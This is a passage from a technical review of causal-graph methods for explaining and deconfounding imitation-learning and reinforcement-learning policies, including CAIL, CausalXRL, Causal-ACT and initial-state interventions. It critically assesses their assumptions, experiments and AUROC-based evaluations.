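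A one in the mask means only that the network may use the variable. It doesn't show whether the network does use it, or how strongly and in which direction the variable pushes the action. The mask also has no arrows between state variables, so it can't show that a pedestrian affects the camera's report, or that braking turns on the light. Finally, the mask is the same at every moment. If a physician considers kidney function only late in an illness, the mask either includes it from the start or leaves it out altogether.

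### Setting only the starting state

Each procedure requires either an expert who answers questions or a measure of success, and these may be unavailable. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires neither, but it does require control over how each demonstration begins.

In the middle of a demonstration, nearly every variable is related to every other because the same earlier events affected them. Far fewer earlier events can affect the first step, and the experimenter can remove their influence on the state by choosing the starting state at random. For the car, she tosses a coin before each drive to decide whether to put a dummy in the road, and then lets the driver take over. The coin can't have affected any earlier braking, so the brake light at the first moment is unrelated to the dummy, although the camera's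 reading is related to it.

For each observed variable, the algorithm looks for a feature of the starting state that is statistically related to both that variable at the first step and at least one of the expert's actions over the next H steps. It keeps the variable if it finds such a feature and masks the variable otherwise. Pfrommer and colleagues measure these relationships with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that is above zero when two quantities depend on each other. Each demonstration supplies one data point per test. The imitator then trains on images reconstructed without the masked variables.

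They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely never masks a variable that the expert responds to. They also prove that randomising the start never causes it to miss a nuisance variable that it would otherwise have caught, and sometimes lets it catch more. These results rest on the following assumptions:

- The causal graph, including the expert's policy, is the same at every time step.
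- The expert responds only to observations that come from the system's underlying state.
- The expert reacts to any relevant observation within H steps.
- The variables have smooth probability distributions, and the graph of the unaltered system is faithful.

The first of these doesn't hold if the expert's reasons change in stages, as CAIL assumes. For example, a physician's decisions on the day of admission can't show what she will consider a week later.

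The algorithm may also keep variables that the expert ignores, because it never tests the link from the observation to the action. In the braking example, it would keep the camera's report even though the driver never looks at the camera, because the dummy affects both the report and the driver's braking. The resulting graph is wrong about the driver, but it selects the right inputs for an imitator that can't see through the windscreen.

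Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous push. Given 1,000 expert demonstrations, the algorithm masked the one variable that encoded the square, and the imitator did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves towards a target, a red dot showed the previous torques. Given 2,000 demonstrations, the imitator clearly beat ordinary behaviour cloning but did worse than one trained with the dot covered by hand, probably because the autoencoder had not separated the dot cleanly from the arm.

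These tests do not show how much randomising the starting state contributes, so the case for the intervention depends on the proofs. There is no previous action at the first step, so the researchers chose the colour of the CartPole square at random. The colour would therefore have been unrelated to the starting state even if they had not randomised that state.

### Masks on a two-armed robot

The 2025 paper *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* applies the search based on returns to a much larger policy. It starts from ACT, a network that outputs 100 movements at a time from a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints. The new version, Causal-ACT, trains with random masks over the features that an image encoder extracts, then runs 50 episodes to choose one mask.

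In the simulated task, one arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. They also trained ACT on new demonstrations in which the number, position and colour of the extra cubes varied.

| Policy | Successful transfers without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT trained with varied extra cubes | 34% to 91% |
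| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 2% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. The paper's text gives 88% for Causal-ACT, but its table lists 88% as the rate at which the robot touched the cube. With the extra cubes still present, ACT succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%.

Causal-ACT improves on ACT by 59 percentage points, and 25 of these remain when the mask is random rather than found by search, so a large part of the benefit comes from training with masks. The 2% occurs because the network never learns to act with all features visible. The encoder produces 512 features at each of 15 × 20 image positions, or 153,600 in total, and each training mask hides each feature with probability 1/2. With so many features, every mask hides almost exactly half of them.

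The mask is nearly useless as an explanation, because fifty returns can't determine 153,600 weights. Countless sets of weights would fit the returns equally well, so the chosen mask can be good for control even if most of its entries are arbitrary. The entries also refer to fixed places in the image, so a mask could succeed by hiding the spots where the extra cubes used to lie. Joint positions are never masked, even though they reflect the robot's earlier movements and could be nuisance variables themselves.

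De Haan and colleagues required disentangled variables. The 2025 paper includes a proof that this is unnecessary, which shows that the function from the action's causes to the action is well defined even if the observed features influence one another. The proof doesn't solve the earlier problem of features that mix a cause with a nuisance variable. The researchers also don't specify whether the 50 search episodes included the extra cubes. If they did, most masks may have scored about equally well; if they didn't, the search had already used the test conditions.

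### Large robot policies in 2026

Causal misidentification persists in the vision-language-action models that now control many research robots. These networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, instructed such policies to pick up a different object from the one they usually handled in a scene. All the policies mostly went for the usual object, although their intermediate predictions responded to the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a packing task in which every training episode began with two burgers on the table and the operator always packed one first. When the researchers varied the scene, the policies lost track of which steps they had completed.

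According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often worsens performance. Copying past actions may be only part of the reason. For policies that navigate by following instructions, *MOON* (2026) found that most of the harm from adding history remained when the researchers replaced the history with copies of the current image or with noise.

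Recent remedies mostly change the policy without recovering a graph. *CofactVLA* (2026) starts from a hand-drawn graph in which the scene and the instruction both affect the action. During training, it compares the policy with a version that isn't given the instruction and penalises the effect of the scene alone. This raised the success rate on real robots in unfamiliar conditions by 52.3 percentage points.

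Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, also use random masks, but to diagnose a finished policy. They blur random patches of the camera images 100 times and record how much the predicted action changes. Across 41 simulated tasks, policies succeeded less often when more of the influential patches lay on irrelevant parts of the scene (correlation −0.77). That is the strongest correlation among the five cut-offs they tried. Unfamiliar tasks may cause both the failures and the influence of irrelevant regions. The method also requires someone to mark those regions beforehand.

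### What each procedure costs

| Procedure | Needed from the expert | Needed from the environment | Reward | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert queries | Answers about chosen states | Runs of the masked policies | None | 20 queries in one MountainCar test |
| Comparing returns | Existing demonstrations | Runs of the masked policies | Total per episode | Tens of episodes |
| Random starting states | New demonstrations | Control and measurement of the starting state | None | 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations |
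| Causal-ACT | Existing demonstrations | Runs of the masked policies | Score per episode | 50 episodes |

A good simulator makes all of these feasible. But a builder who has a simulator and a reward could also train a policy by trial and error, without an expert. Comparing returns is therefore most attractive when the builder can run a few dozen episodes but not many more.

In a hospital, nobody can let masked policies treat patients or assign illnesses at random. Asking physicians about written cases is realistic if the cases include whatever the physicians would notice at the bedside. The published procedure obtains its states by letting the policies act, so the builder would have to write the cases or take them from records instead. If physicians cannot be asked either, the expert's causes may be impossible to identify, but the builder can still experiment on the imitator.

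## Building a graph from a finished policy's behaviour

A builder can run a finished imitator, record what it does, and learn a graph from the recordings, without retraining it or looking inside its network. This gives a post-hoc graph, whereas CAIL's graph is built into the policy. Most researchers who developed post-hoc methods wanted to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, and one group works on controllers that plan by calculation. None of them tested an imitator. Their methods should work on one, but this is an inference from the inputs, which are mainly recorded states and actions that any policy can produce. Some methods also need a reward, which the builder of an imitator may have to define.

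### Action influence models

Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced the action influence model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). It is a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to an action. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. For instance, the number of workers has an arrow to the number of supply depots only when the agent builds a supply depot. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, then use regression to estimate the size of each effect from the steps at which the agent took that arrow's action.

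To explain an action, the method starts at the variable the action changes, follows the arrows to the reward, and reports the first and last links of the chain. It can also explain why the agent did not do something else. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three. The explanation is that having more depots will eventually let the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

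These arrows start at the action and lead into the environment, so they describe what an action achieves, not what prompted it. This is a serious limitation when explaining imitators. In the braking example, the driver and the imitator drive the same car, so they would have the same action influence model. It would explain both as braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian, although the imitator brakes because of the brake light.

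Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict the agent's next action. They calculated how much each action would change its variable and predicted the one with the largest change. With the best of three types of regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 86.0% in CartPole, but only 56.9% to 74.2% in the other four tasks. This method assumes that the agent always takes the action with the largest effect, which need not be true of an imitator. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group added a decision tree trained to represent the agent's policy, which provides the link from states to actions that the earlier models lacked.

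*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the hand-drawn graph as the shortcoming of this work, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge it too. The regressions can't add an arrow that the person drawing the graph left out.

### Finding the arrows with independence tests

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the arrows from recordings instead. Their inputs are the current state variables and actions, and their outputs are the next state and outcomes such as a crash. An input u gets an arrow to an output v if the two are still related once all the other inputs are held fixed:

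u → v exactly when u and v are dependent given every other input.

Every arrow runs from an input to an output, so the graph can't contain a loop. A neural network then learns how strongly each state variable matters under each action, which turns the single graph into an action influence model. In a small environment designed to contain misleading correlations, this procedure classified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action gave 97.0%, and using the network's weights without the independence tests gave 90.0%.

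Yu and colleagues also applied the method to a finished policy that lands a spacecraft in a simulator. They recorded 150,000 steps while adding random noise to the policy's actions. The noise is important because many policies always choose the same action in the same state. Without noise, the action doesn't vary once the test holds the state fixed, so the test can't detect its effects. The same problem arose earlier when the past exactly determined the present.

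The light-copying imitator is an extreme case because, when it drives, it either brakes at every step or never brakes. The light and the braking are then constant, so no analysis of the recordings would find an arrow between them, even though the light completely determines the imitator's choice. If the builder overrides the brakes at a few random steps, both begin to vary. She should record both the action the imitator chose and the action the car carried out, because the arrow from the light leads to the chosen action, while the arrow to the next light starts from the action carried out.

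Even with noise, the recordings may not reveal every causal link. In the landing task, the method found no causes for whether the spacecraft had come to rest. Yu and colleagues explain that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover them, but also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the policy. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a lack of informative recordings is no evidence about the policy's priorities. They found a similar gap in StarCraft II, where the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money. Workers bring in money, but the agent had rarely tried building more of them.

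### CausalXRL

CausalXRL, the method by Zhang and colleagues that replaces independence tests with fitted models, works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy and convert each step into a list of named variables. Discard any step at which none of them has changed.
2. Calculate how much each variable changes from one step to the next. Standardise the numerical variables, so that 0 stands for the average and 1 for one standard deviation above it.
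3. For each ordered pair of variables, X and Y, fit a model that predicts the change in Y from X and the remaining variables.
4. Use the model to estimate the effect of switching X from 0 to 1 while the remaining variables keep their values. Collect many such estimates.
5. Draw an arrow from X to Y if the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the estimates excludes zero.

The models are Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Each one adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and gives a measure of its uncertainty.

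Suppose the policy drives a car and the builder wants to know whether the distance to the car in front affects the speed. The distance averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10, so switching it from 0 to 1 means increasing the distance from 30 to 40 metres. In one situation, the model predicts that the speed will fall by 0.2 km/h at 30 metres and rise by 0.4 km/h at 40 metres. The estimated effect is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 km/h. If the middle 95% of all the estimates lie between 0.1 and 1.2, the builder draws an arrow from distance to speed. The builder would leave out an arrow from the radio's volume if the middle 95% of its estimates lay between −0.3 and 0.4.

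The arrow from distance to speed combines two of the systems distinguished earlier, the policy and the car. A larger gap makes the policy accelerate, and accelerating makes the car go faster. Separating the two requires a node for the accelerator. In the strategy game MicroRTS, CausalXRL's nodes are the numbers of units of each type. It has no nodes for actions, so its arrows combine the agent's choices with the rules of the game and the opponent's behaviour.

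The percentile rule can miss an influence that changes direction, because the range of estimates then includes zero. For example, if a driver accelerates when the front car's motion matches its tail light, the same change in motion makes him accelerate in some situations and stop accelerating in others. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping the estimates by situation and drawing an arrow if any group shows a consistent effect.

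### How well CausalXRL predicts actions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the causes of an action in CausalXRL's graphs are enough to predict that action. They recorded 200 episodes of trained agents and compared the predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree. They also timed the graph search against PC and FCI, the two algorithms mentioned earlier that use independence tests.

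| Task | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC time | FCI time | CausalXRL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

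CausalXRL was more accurate than the decision tree in every task except CartPole, the simplest. But three features of the test make it hard to attribute this accuracy to the graph. The test left out situations in which the action had no causes in the graph, which are the ones where the explanation fails. The predictions also used variables that the graph does not identify as causes, so the causes alone may not be enough. And BART is a more flexible predictor than a single decision tree, so it might have been more accurate even without a graph. A comparison with BART using all the variables would have settled whether it was.

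The speed advantage is clear but matters little at this size, since even the slowest search took less than half a minute. It would matter more with many variables. CausalXRL considers each pair once, so the number of models grows with the square of the number of variables, but the number of independence tests can grow much faster when variables have many neighbours in the graph.

### What CausalXRL assumes

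CausalXRL's estimates are causal only if the recordings include every relevant variable, which Zhang and colleagues assume. This assumption is doubtful when the nodes summarise what the policy sees. For example, the MicroRTS agent sees the whole map, but the unit counts leave out where the units are. If approaching enemies both kill workers and lead the agent to build heavy units, the graph may contain a false arrow from workers to heavy units. Events that tend to happen at the same stage of the game could also look like cause and effect, so the researchers included elapsed time in the models, though they left it out of the drawings.

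Unlike CAIL, CausalXRL allows loops. In one MicroRTS situation, ranged units had a negative effect on heavy units (−0.88), and heavy units had a negative effect on ranged units (−0.55). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, because building more of one leaves less for the other. CAIL's acyclicity constraint would have excluded one of these arrows from each template.

The loop also shows how much the graph depends on the percentile rule. In an example with unit counts, Zhang and colleagues first kept an arrow only if the middle 90% of its estimates excluded zero. When they required the middle 95% to exclude zero, the graph lost five arrows. Two of these, from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units, reflect the game's rules, since bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. Widening the range to 99% removed three more, including both arrows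 between heavy and ranged units. A missing arrow in such a graph is therefore weak evidence of no influence. A builder can repeat the analysis with several ranges and mark the arrows that appear every time.

Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a surrogate for the policy's behaviour over the recorded runs. They do not claim that it recovers the agent's internal reasoning or what its network computes. Two policies that behaved identically in all the recordings would have the same graph, even if one responded to pedestrians and the other to something that always accompanied them.

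### Adapting the method to an imitator

Applied literally, CausalXRL could give an arrow into an action the wrong sign. It uses the value of X now to predict how much Y changes by the next step, but a policy normally responds to the current state at once. If the light-copying imitator runs on the driver's recorded states, it is already braking whenever the light is on, so at the next step it can only continue or stop. When the light is off, it is not braking, so it can only stay that way or start. At the rates assumed earlier, braking changes by −0.10 on average after a step with the light on and by +0.01 after a step with it off. The estimated effect of the light is therefore about −0.11, which wrongly suggests that the light makes the imitator brake less.

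Predicting the action itself from the state at the same step fixes this and gives the light its correct effect of 1. Predicting changes still makes sense for state variables, because they take time to respond.

To find the arrows into an imitator's actions, it is even easier to change the policy's inputs one at a time, which needs no regression and no assumption about unrecorded variables. The builder needs a method like CausalXRL when she has only recordings of the policy, when the nodes are summaries she can't set directly, or when she wants to know how an action affects the policy's later inputs through the environment.

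### Perturbing the actions and observing the return

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask why a policy succeeds or fails over a whole episode. They add a small random shift to each of the policy's actions, record the return, and look for a much simpler causal model that responds to the shifts in the same way.

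The simple model has only two variables. Y is the return, and Z is a single number that summarises all the states and actions in the episode. They are related by

Y = αZ + constant + noise.

A function τ calculates Z from the states and actions, and a function ω converts the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z. If α is 3 and ω converts a set of shifts into an increase of 2 in Z, the average return should rise by 6. Training adjusts τ, ω and the simple model so that these predictions match what happens when the real policy runs with those shifts. Kekić and colleagues call this match interventional consistency.

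The graph's single arrow from Z to Y gives little information, so the explanation is in τ and ω. τ is a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, so the researchers can draw it as a heat map showing which values raise or lower the expected return, and when. The heat map for ω shows which changes to the actions would increase that return.

An explanation like this would be of little use if many different summaries matched the data equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point. Their proof requires that:

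- Random noise adds to the states, actions and rewards, and the noise in the rewards is independent of the rest.
- The noise in the states and actions has a sufficiently regular distribution.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The match is perfect for every possible shift in the states and actions.

The result doesn't guarantee that a perfect summary exists. The experiments also fall well short of the last condition, because they shift only the actions and use a finite number of shifts. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave part of the possible range untested, infinitely many summaries can fit by their measure. They therefore add a penalty that favours summaries with a bell-shaped distribution. In artificial systems with a known right answer, training came close to that answer, and the penalty helped most when the shifts were small compared with the noise.

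The researchers then examined two policies that swing a pendulum upright. The first earned higher rewards when it swung the pendulum clockwise from the lower right than anticlockwise from the lower left, although the task is symmetrical. They confirmed the difference by comparing average rewards for the two starting positions. An earlier version of the method, limited to linear functions, missed it. For the second policy, ω indicated that more torque in the negative direction would help, especially late in the episode. Recordings showed that this was because the policy sometimes let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full turn.

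In simulated table tennis, returns were high when the robot swung its arm back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and low when it swung forward too early. The robot also had more trouble with balls that flew towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. Most of the 400 missed balls examined passed above the racket or on its outer side, which fits this pattern.

These findings would be useful to someone repairing an imitator, but they don't identify the inputs that prompt its actions. The heat map shows that swinging too early is bad, but not whether the robot swings early because of the ball or because of its own previous movement. The method also requires a lot of computation. For each policy, Kekić and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 sets of shifts, or 10 million episodes in all. This took about 150 hours of processor time for a pendulum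 policy and 3,400 for table tennis, so the method is realistic only in a simulator. The shifts must also be strong enough to affect the return without changing the behaviour that the builder wants to explain. They chose strengths at which performance was just beginning to suffer.

### Controllers that plan ahead

A model predictive controller uses a model of the system and a forecast to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. For example, it may heat a greenhouse while the air is still warm because cold weather is forecast. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) explains such decisions by combining three sources of evidence. The first is a hand-built graph of the physical system. The second is the KKT multipliers from the controller's calculation, which show how much each limit, such as a minimum temperature, constrains the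 plan. The third is the output of PCMCI, an algorithm that looks for delayed causal relationships in time series. For the greenhouse, PCMCI searched three months of records for delays of up to 12 hours.

The researchers measured answer correctness, an automated score from 0 to 1 for how well an explanation matches the reasons human annotators gave. The combined method scored 0.478 for the greenhouse, 0.394 for a building's heating and cooling, and 0.406 for a chemical plant. LIME, a common tool that scores the inputs to a single decision, reached 0.311 for the greenhouse. Removing PCMCI, the causal discovery method, lowered the score to 0.324 for the greenhouse and 0.216 for the building, but raised it slightly to 0.415 for the chemical plant. PCMCI alone scored 0.257 for the greenhouse, so causal discovery helped mainly in combination with other evidence. Experts who rated the explanations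 agreed little about their accuracy, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Engineers sometimes train an imitator to replace a slow controller of this kind. The method could then explain the expert but not the imitator, which has no limits or multipliers to inspect. Without the multipliers, the method's greenhouse score fell to 0.325, barely above LIME's. Naagarajan and colleagues leave learned controllers to future work.

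### When to prefer a post-hoc graph

A post-hoc graph is the only option if the builder can't retrain the policy, for instance because a supplier provides access to its outputs but not its weights. It is also the better choice when engineers have already tested and approved the policy, because retraining with CAIL would produce a different policy and the graph would explain that one instead. Post-hoc methods also make policies easier to compare, because the builder can run the same procedure on each, while the weights in two CAIL graphs may have different scales.

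The main argument for building the graph into the agent is that the same model then produces both the explanation and the behaviour. Yu and colleagues make this argument for their method, which can also train the agent on experience simulated by the causal model. Its rewards were close to those achieved with ordinary models that have no readable graph. But the agent's policy is still a separate network and is not restricted to the variables in the graph. CAIL connects the graph and policy more closely, although inputs can still affect its actions in ways the arrows don't show.

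Neither CAIL nor a post-hoc graph can guarantee that a variable has no influence. A post-hoc graph covers only the situations that the builder recorded or tried, so it may miss a rare influence. A builder who needs the guarantee is safer masking the variable, as de Haan and colleagues do.

CAIL's training requires running the policy to collect trajectories, which in a hospital would mean treating patients as it recommends. A graph built after training avoids this. The builder can give the finished policy past patients' records, change one measurement at a time, and note which drugs it recommends. This reveals the arrows from symptoms to drugs, but not the drugs' effects on later symptoms.

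None of the post-hoc papers compares its graph with one built into the same policy, so no experimental evidence favours either approach in general. For an imitator with a moderate number of named inputs, changing the inputs directly is the easiest way to start and requires the fewest assumptions. It also works on a CAIL policy, where it can reveal a dependence on the previous action that the built-in graph leaves out.

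## Testing whether the graph is right

A builder can test a finished graph against a known answer or against the imitator's behaviour when its inputs change. Less directly, she can measure how well the imitator does its task. These tests can disagree. For the imitator that brakes exactly when the brake light is on, a graph with a single arrow from the light to braking has perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches what the imitator does. The same graph is wrong when compared with the driver's graph, because the driver never looks at the light. The imitator agrees with the driver at 98% of the recorded steps but can't drive the car.

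Above all, an explanation of an imitator must accurately reflect how the imitator chooses its actions. The published experiments on CAIL measure agreement with a known graph and performance on the task. Zhao and colleagues report no experiment in which they change the trained imitator's inputs and compare the resulting actions with the graph's arrows.

### How AUROC scores a graph

A learned graph gives every possible arrow a weight, and the builder has to choose a threshold before drawing it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores the weights without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow has a larger weight than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

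AUROC = P(real > false) + ½ P(real = false).

A real arrow is one in the true graph, and a false arrow is any other possible arrow. Suppose two real arrows have weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and three false ones have weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The real arrow has the larger weight in five of the six real-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random weights score 0.5 on average.

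### CAIL on simulated oscillators

Zhao and colleagues used the Kuramoto model, a simulation of oscillators that pull one another towards a common rhythm. They chose which oscillators influence which, so they knew the true graph. They labelled some oscillators as actions: 1 of 5, 2 of 10 and 8 of 50. Each dataset has 500 sequences of 100 time steps. The graph stays fixed in one version and switches among three graphs in the other. CAIL had three templates, which matches the number of graphs in the switching version.

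They compared CAIL with seven methods for finding causal graphs in time series. The two that matter here are ACD, which trains one network to infer graphs for many related systems, and SRU, which fits a recurrent network to each variable. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Oscillators | Graph | CAIL's AUROC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixed | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.04 (ACD) |
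| 10 | Fixed | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.03 (ACD) |
| 50 | Fixed | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.02 (ACD) |
| 5 | Switching | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.03 (SRU) |
| 10 | Switching | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.02 (ACD) |
| 50 | Switching | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.04 (ACD) |

CAIL's lead is large when the graph is fixed. When the graph switches among 5 oscillators, the lead is smaller than CAIL's own variation between runs. In that test, the researchers gave SRU the identity of the current graph at each step but gave CAIL only the number of graphs, and someone building a model from real data would have neither piece of information.

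The researchers may also have used the true graph to choose each method's settings. For every method, they searched for the settings "with the best performance on each dataset", but they don't specify how they measured performance. If they used AUROC, the search relied on the true graph. The comparison between methods would still be fair, but the scores would be higher than someone building a graph without knowing the true one could expect.

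### The closest rival's own results

*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ACD, reports an AUROC of 0.952 for the method on five oscillators. This is about the same as CAIL's 0.95 and well above the 0.82 that ACD scores in the CAIL comparison.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain the gap. Löwe and colleagues trained ACD on 50,000 samples with differing graphs, so it could learn from all of them how one oscillator affects another. The CAIL data with a fixed graph contain only 500 sequences. When Löwe and colleagues tried ACD on a problem with a single graph, simulated brain scans of 15 regions, it scored 0.688, while a simple measure of mutual information scored 0.728. The figure of 0.82 is therefore believable, but it comes from a setting that does not suit ACD. Given recordings of many related systems, ACD might do as well as CAIL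 or better.

The two groups may also have used different kinds of graph. Zhao and colleagues cite the ACD paper as the source of their oscillator data, but they describe their true graphs as acyclic, meaning free of loops. In ACD's framework, the graph that summarises which oscillator influences which may contain loops. If each possible arrow had an independent 50% chance of being present, only about 3% of graphs on five oscillators would be acyclic, and about 3 in a billion on ten.

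Their scores suggest that this description is right. CAIL's acyclicity constraint pushes at least one arrow in every loop to zero. A real arrow with zero weight can at best tie with the false ones, so if a fraction m of the real arrows has zero weight, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − m/2. A score of 0.98 means that m is at most 4%. Unless tiny leftover weights preserved the ranking, almost all the real arrows must have fitted into a graph without loops. In that case, the constraint built a correct assumption into CAIL that ACD and SRU lacked. It would not help in this way with a policy that controls its surroundings, because feedback between states and actions is normal there.

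### What the oscillator test measures

An oscillator labelled as an action behaves like any other, and no expert controls it. The score therefore measures how well CAIL recovers the graph that generated the data, while the stated aim is to explain the imitator. The imitator's graph matches the data-generating graph if the imitator relies on exactly the variables that drive the recorded actions. That is plausible here, because the recordings include all the oscillators and nothing outside them influences the motion. A match is least likely where an explanation would be most useful, such as when an imitator has picked up a nuisance variable. The correct graph for the light-copying imitator, for example, would score badly against the graph that generated its training data.

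Most of the arrows in the score also don't involve actions. With 50 oscillators there are 2,450 possible arrows between different oscillators, and only 42 × 8 = 336 of them, or 14%, run from a state variable to an action. A method that got every other arrow right but shuffled the weights of those 336 at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.93, which is higher than CAIL's 0.91. CAIL's state-to-action arrows may be much better than random, but Zhao and colleagues don't score them separately, which anyone repeating the test should do.

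### How many of the drawn arrows are real

Most of the arrows in a graph can be false even when the AUROC is high, because false arrows usually far outnumber real ones among the possible arrows. Suppose that 245 of 2,450 possible arrows are real, and that the builder picks a threshold that accepts 80% of the real arrows and 20% of the false ones. The graph will contain 196 real arrows and 441 false ones, so only 31% of its arrows are real. If the weights of real and false arrows both followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88.

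A stricter threshold rejects more of the false arrows but also misses more of the real ones. On the same bell curves, a threshold that accepts only 2% of the false arrows would accept about 36% of the real ones. The drawing would have 87 real arrows and 44 false ones, so two thirds of its arrows would be real.

A builder who knows the true graph should therefore report both percentages for the threshold she used. She can also report the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the graph. The structural intervention distance measures how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions, so it suits a reader who wants to know what would happen if someone changed a variable.

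### Predicting the expert's actions

For the task itself, Zhao and colleagues compared CAIL with the same network without a graph, which predicts actions from all the state variables. They used records of 6,620 patients with sepsis and 8,284 with what they call comorbidity from MIMIC-IV, an intensive-care database. They also used three small simulated mazes. The agent has to find its way between rooms in FourRoom, avoid lava in LavaGap, and pick up a key and unlock a door in DoorKey.

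| Task | Measure | CAIL | Without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Sepsis | AUROC | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Comorbidity | Accuracy | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Comorbidity | AUROC | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| FourRoom | Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| FourRoom | Mean reward | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| LavaGap | Accuracy | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| LavaGap | Mean reward | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| DoorKey | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90.4% |
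| DoorKey | Mean reward | 0.876 | 0.874 |

The AUROC in this table measures how well the policy's probabilities separate the drugs that physicians gave from those they didn't, not whether the graph's arrows are correct. It is more informative than accuracy because a patient probably receives few of the 14 drugs at a time. If physicians gave each drug at 3% of steps, an imitator that never prescribed anything would be 97% accurate.

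These results support the claim that using the graph reduces accuracy very little. Most of the differences are tiny, and the researchers give no error margins, so even the largest, on sepsis, may be due to chance. The oscillator results are similar. With ten oscillators and a fixed graph, CAIL's prediction error was 0.0063, compared with 0.0065 without the graph.

Good predictions don't show that the arrows in CAIL's graph are correct, because information can reach an action by routes that bypass the graph. The researchers also measured accuracy on the expert's own trajectories, where an imitator can score well by relying on a nuisance variable.

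An imitator can usually choose the expert's action and still earn little reward. In FourRoom, CAIL chose the expert's action 90% of the time but earned a mean reward of only 0.29, in a maze whose standard version has a maximum of 1. In LavaGap it was slightly less accurate but earned 0.95. Compounding errors may explain part of the difference. If a route needs 12 correct moves in a row, an imitator that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete it on 28% of its attempts.

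The network without a graph did equally badly in FourRoom, so the graph did not cause the poor performance. An explanation ought to help when an imitator performs poorly, but Zhao and colleagues did not use CAIL's graph to find out what went wrong. Their case studies cover only the oscillators and the hospital records. The hospital records have no known graph, so the researchers compared the arrows in CAIL's graph with rules drawn up by doctors.

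### Changing parts of CAIL

Zhao and colleagues also varied CAIL's design and settings. The most striking result came from changing the number of rounds of message passing, which they tested on ten oscillators with both CAIL's own edge-aware layers and standard graph convolutional layers.

| Rounds | Edge-aware, fixed graph | Standard, fixed graph | Edge-aware, switching | Standard, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
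| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With a third round, CAIL's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.59, not far above chance. The researchers say the standard layers decline because those layers work best when connected nodes are alike. That doesn't explain why the edge-aware layers collapse, since the researchers designed them to avoid this problem. Extra rounds may let information arrive by so many indirect paths that training no longer needs the direct arrows, but this can't be the whole explanation, because two rounds also allow indirect paths and still score 0.98.

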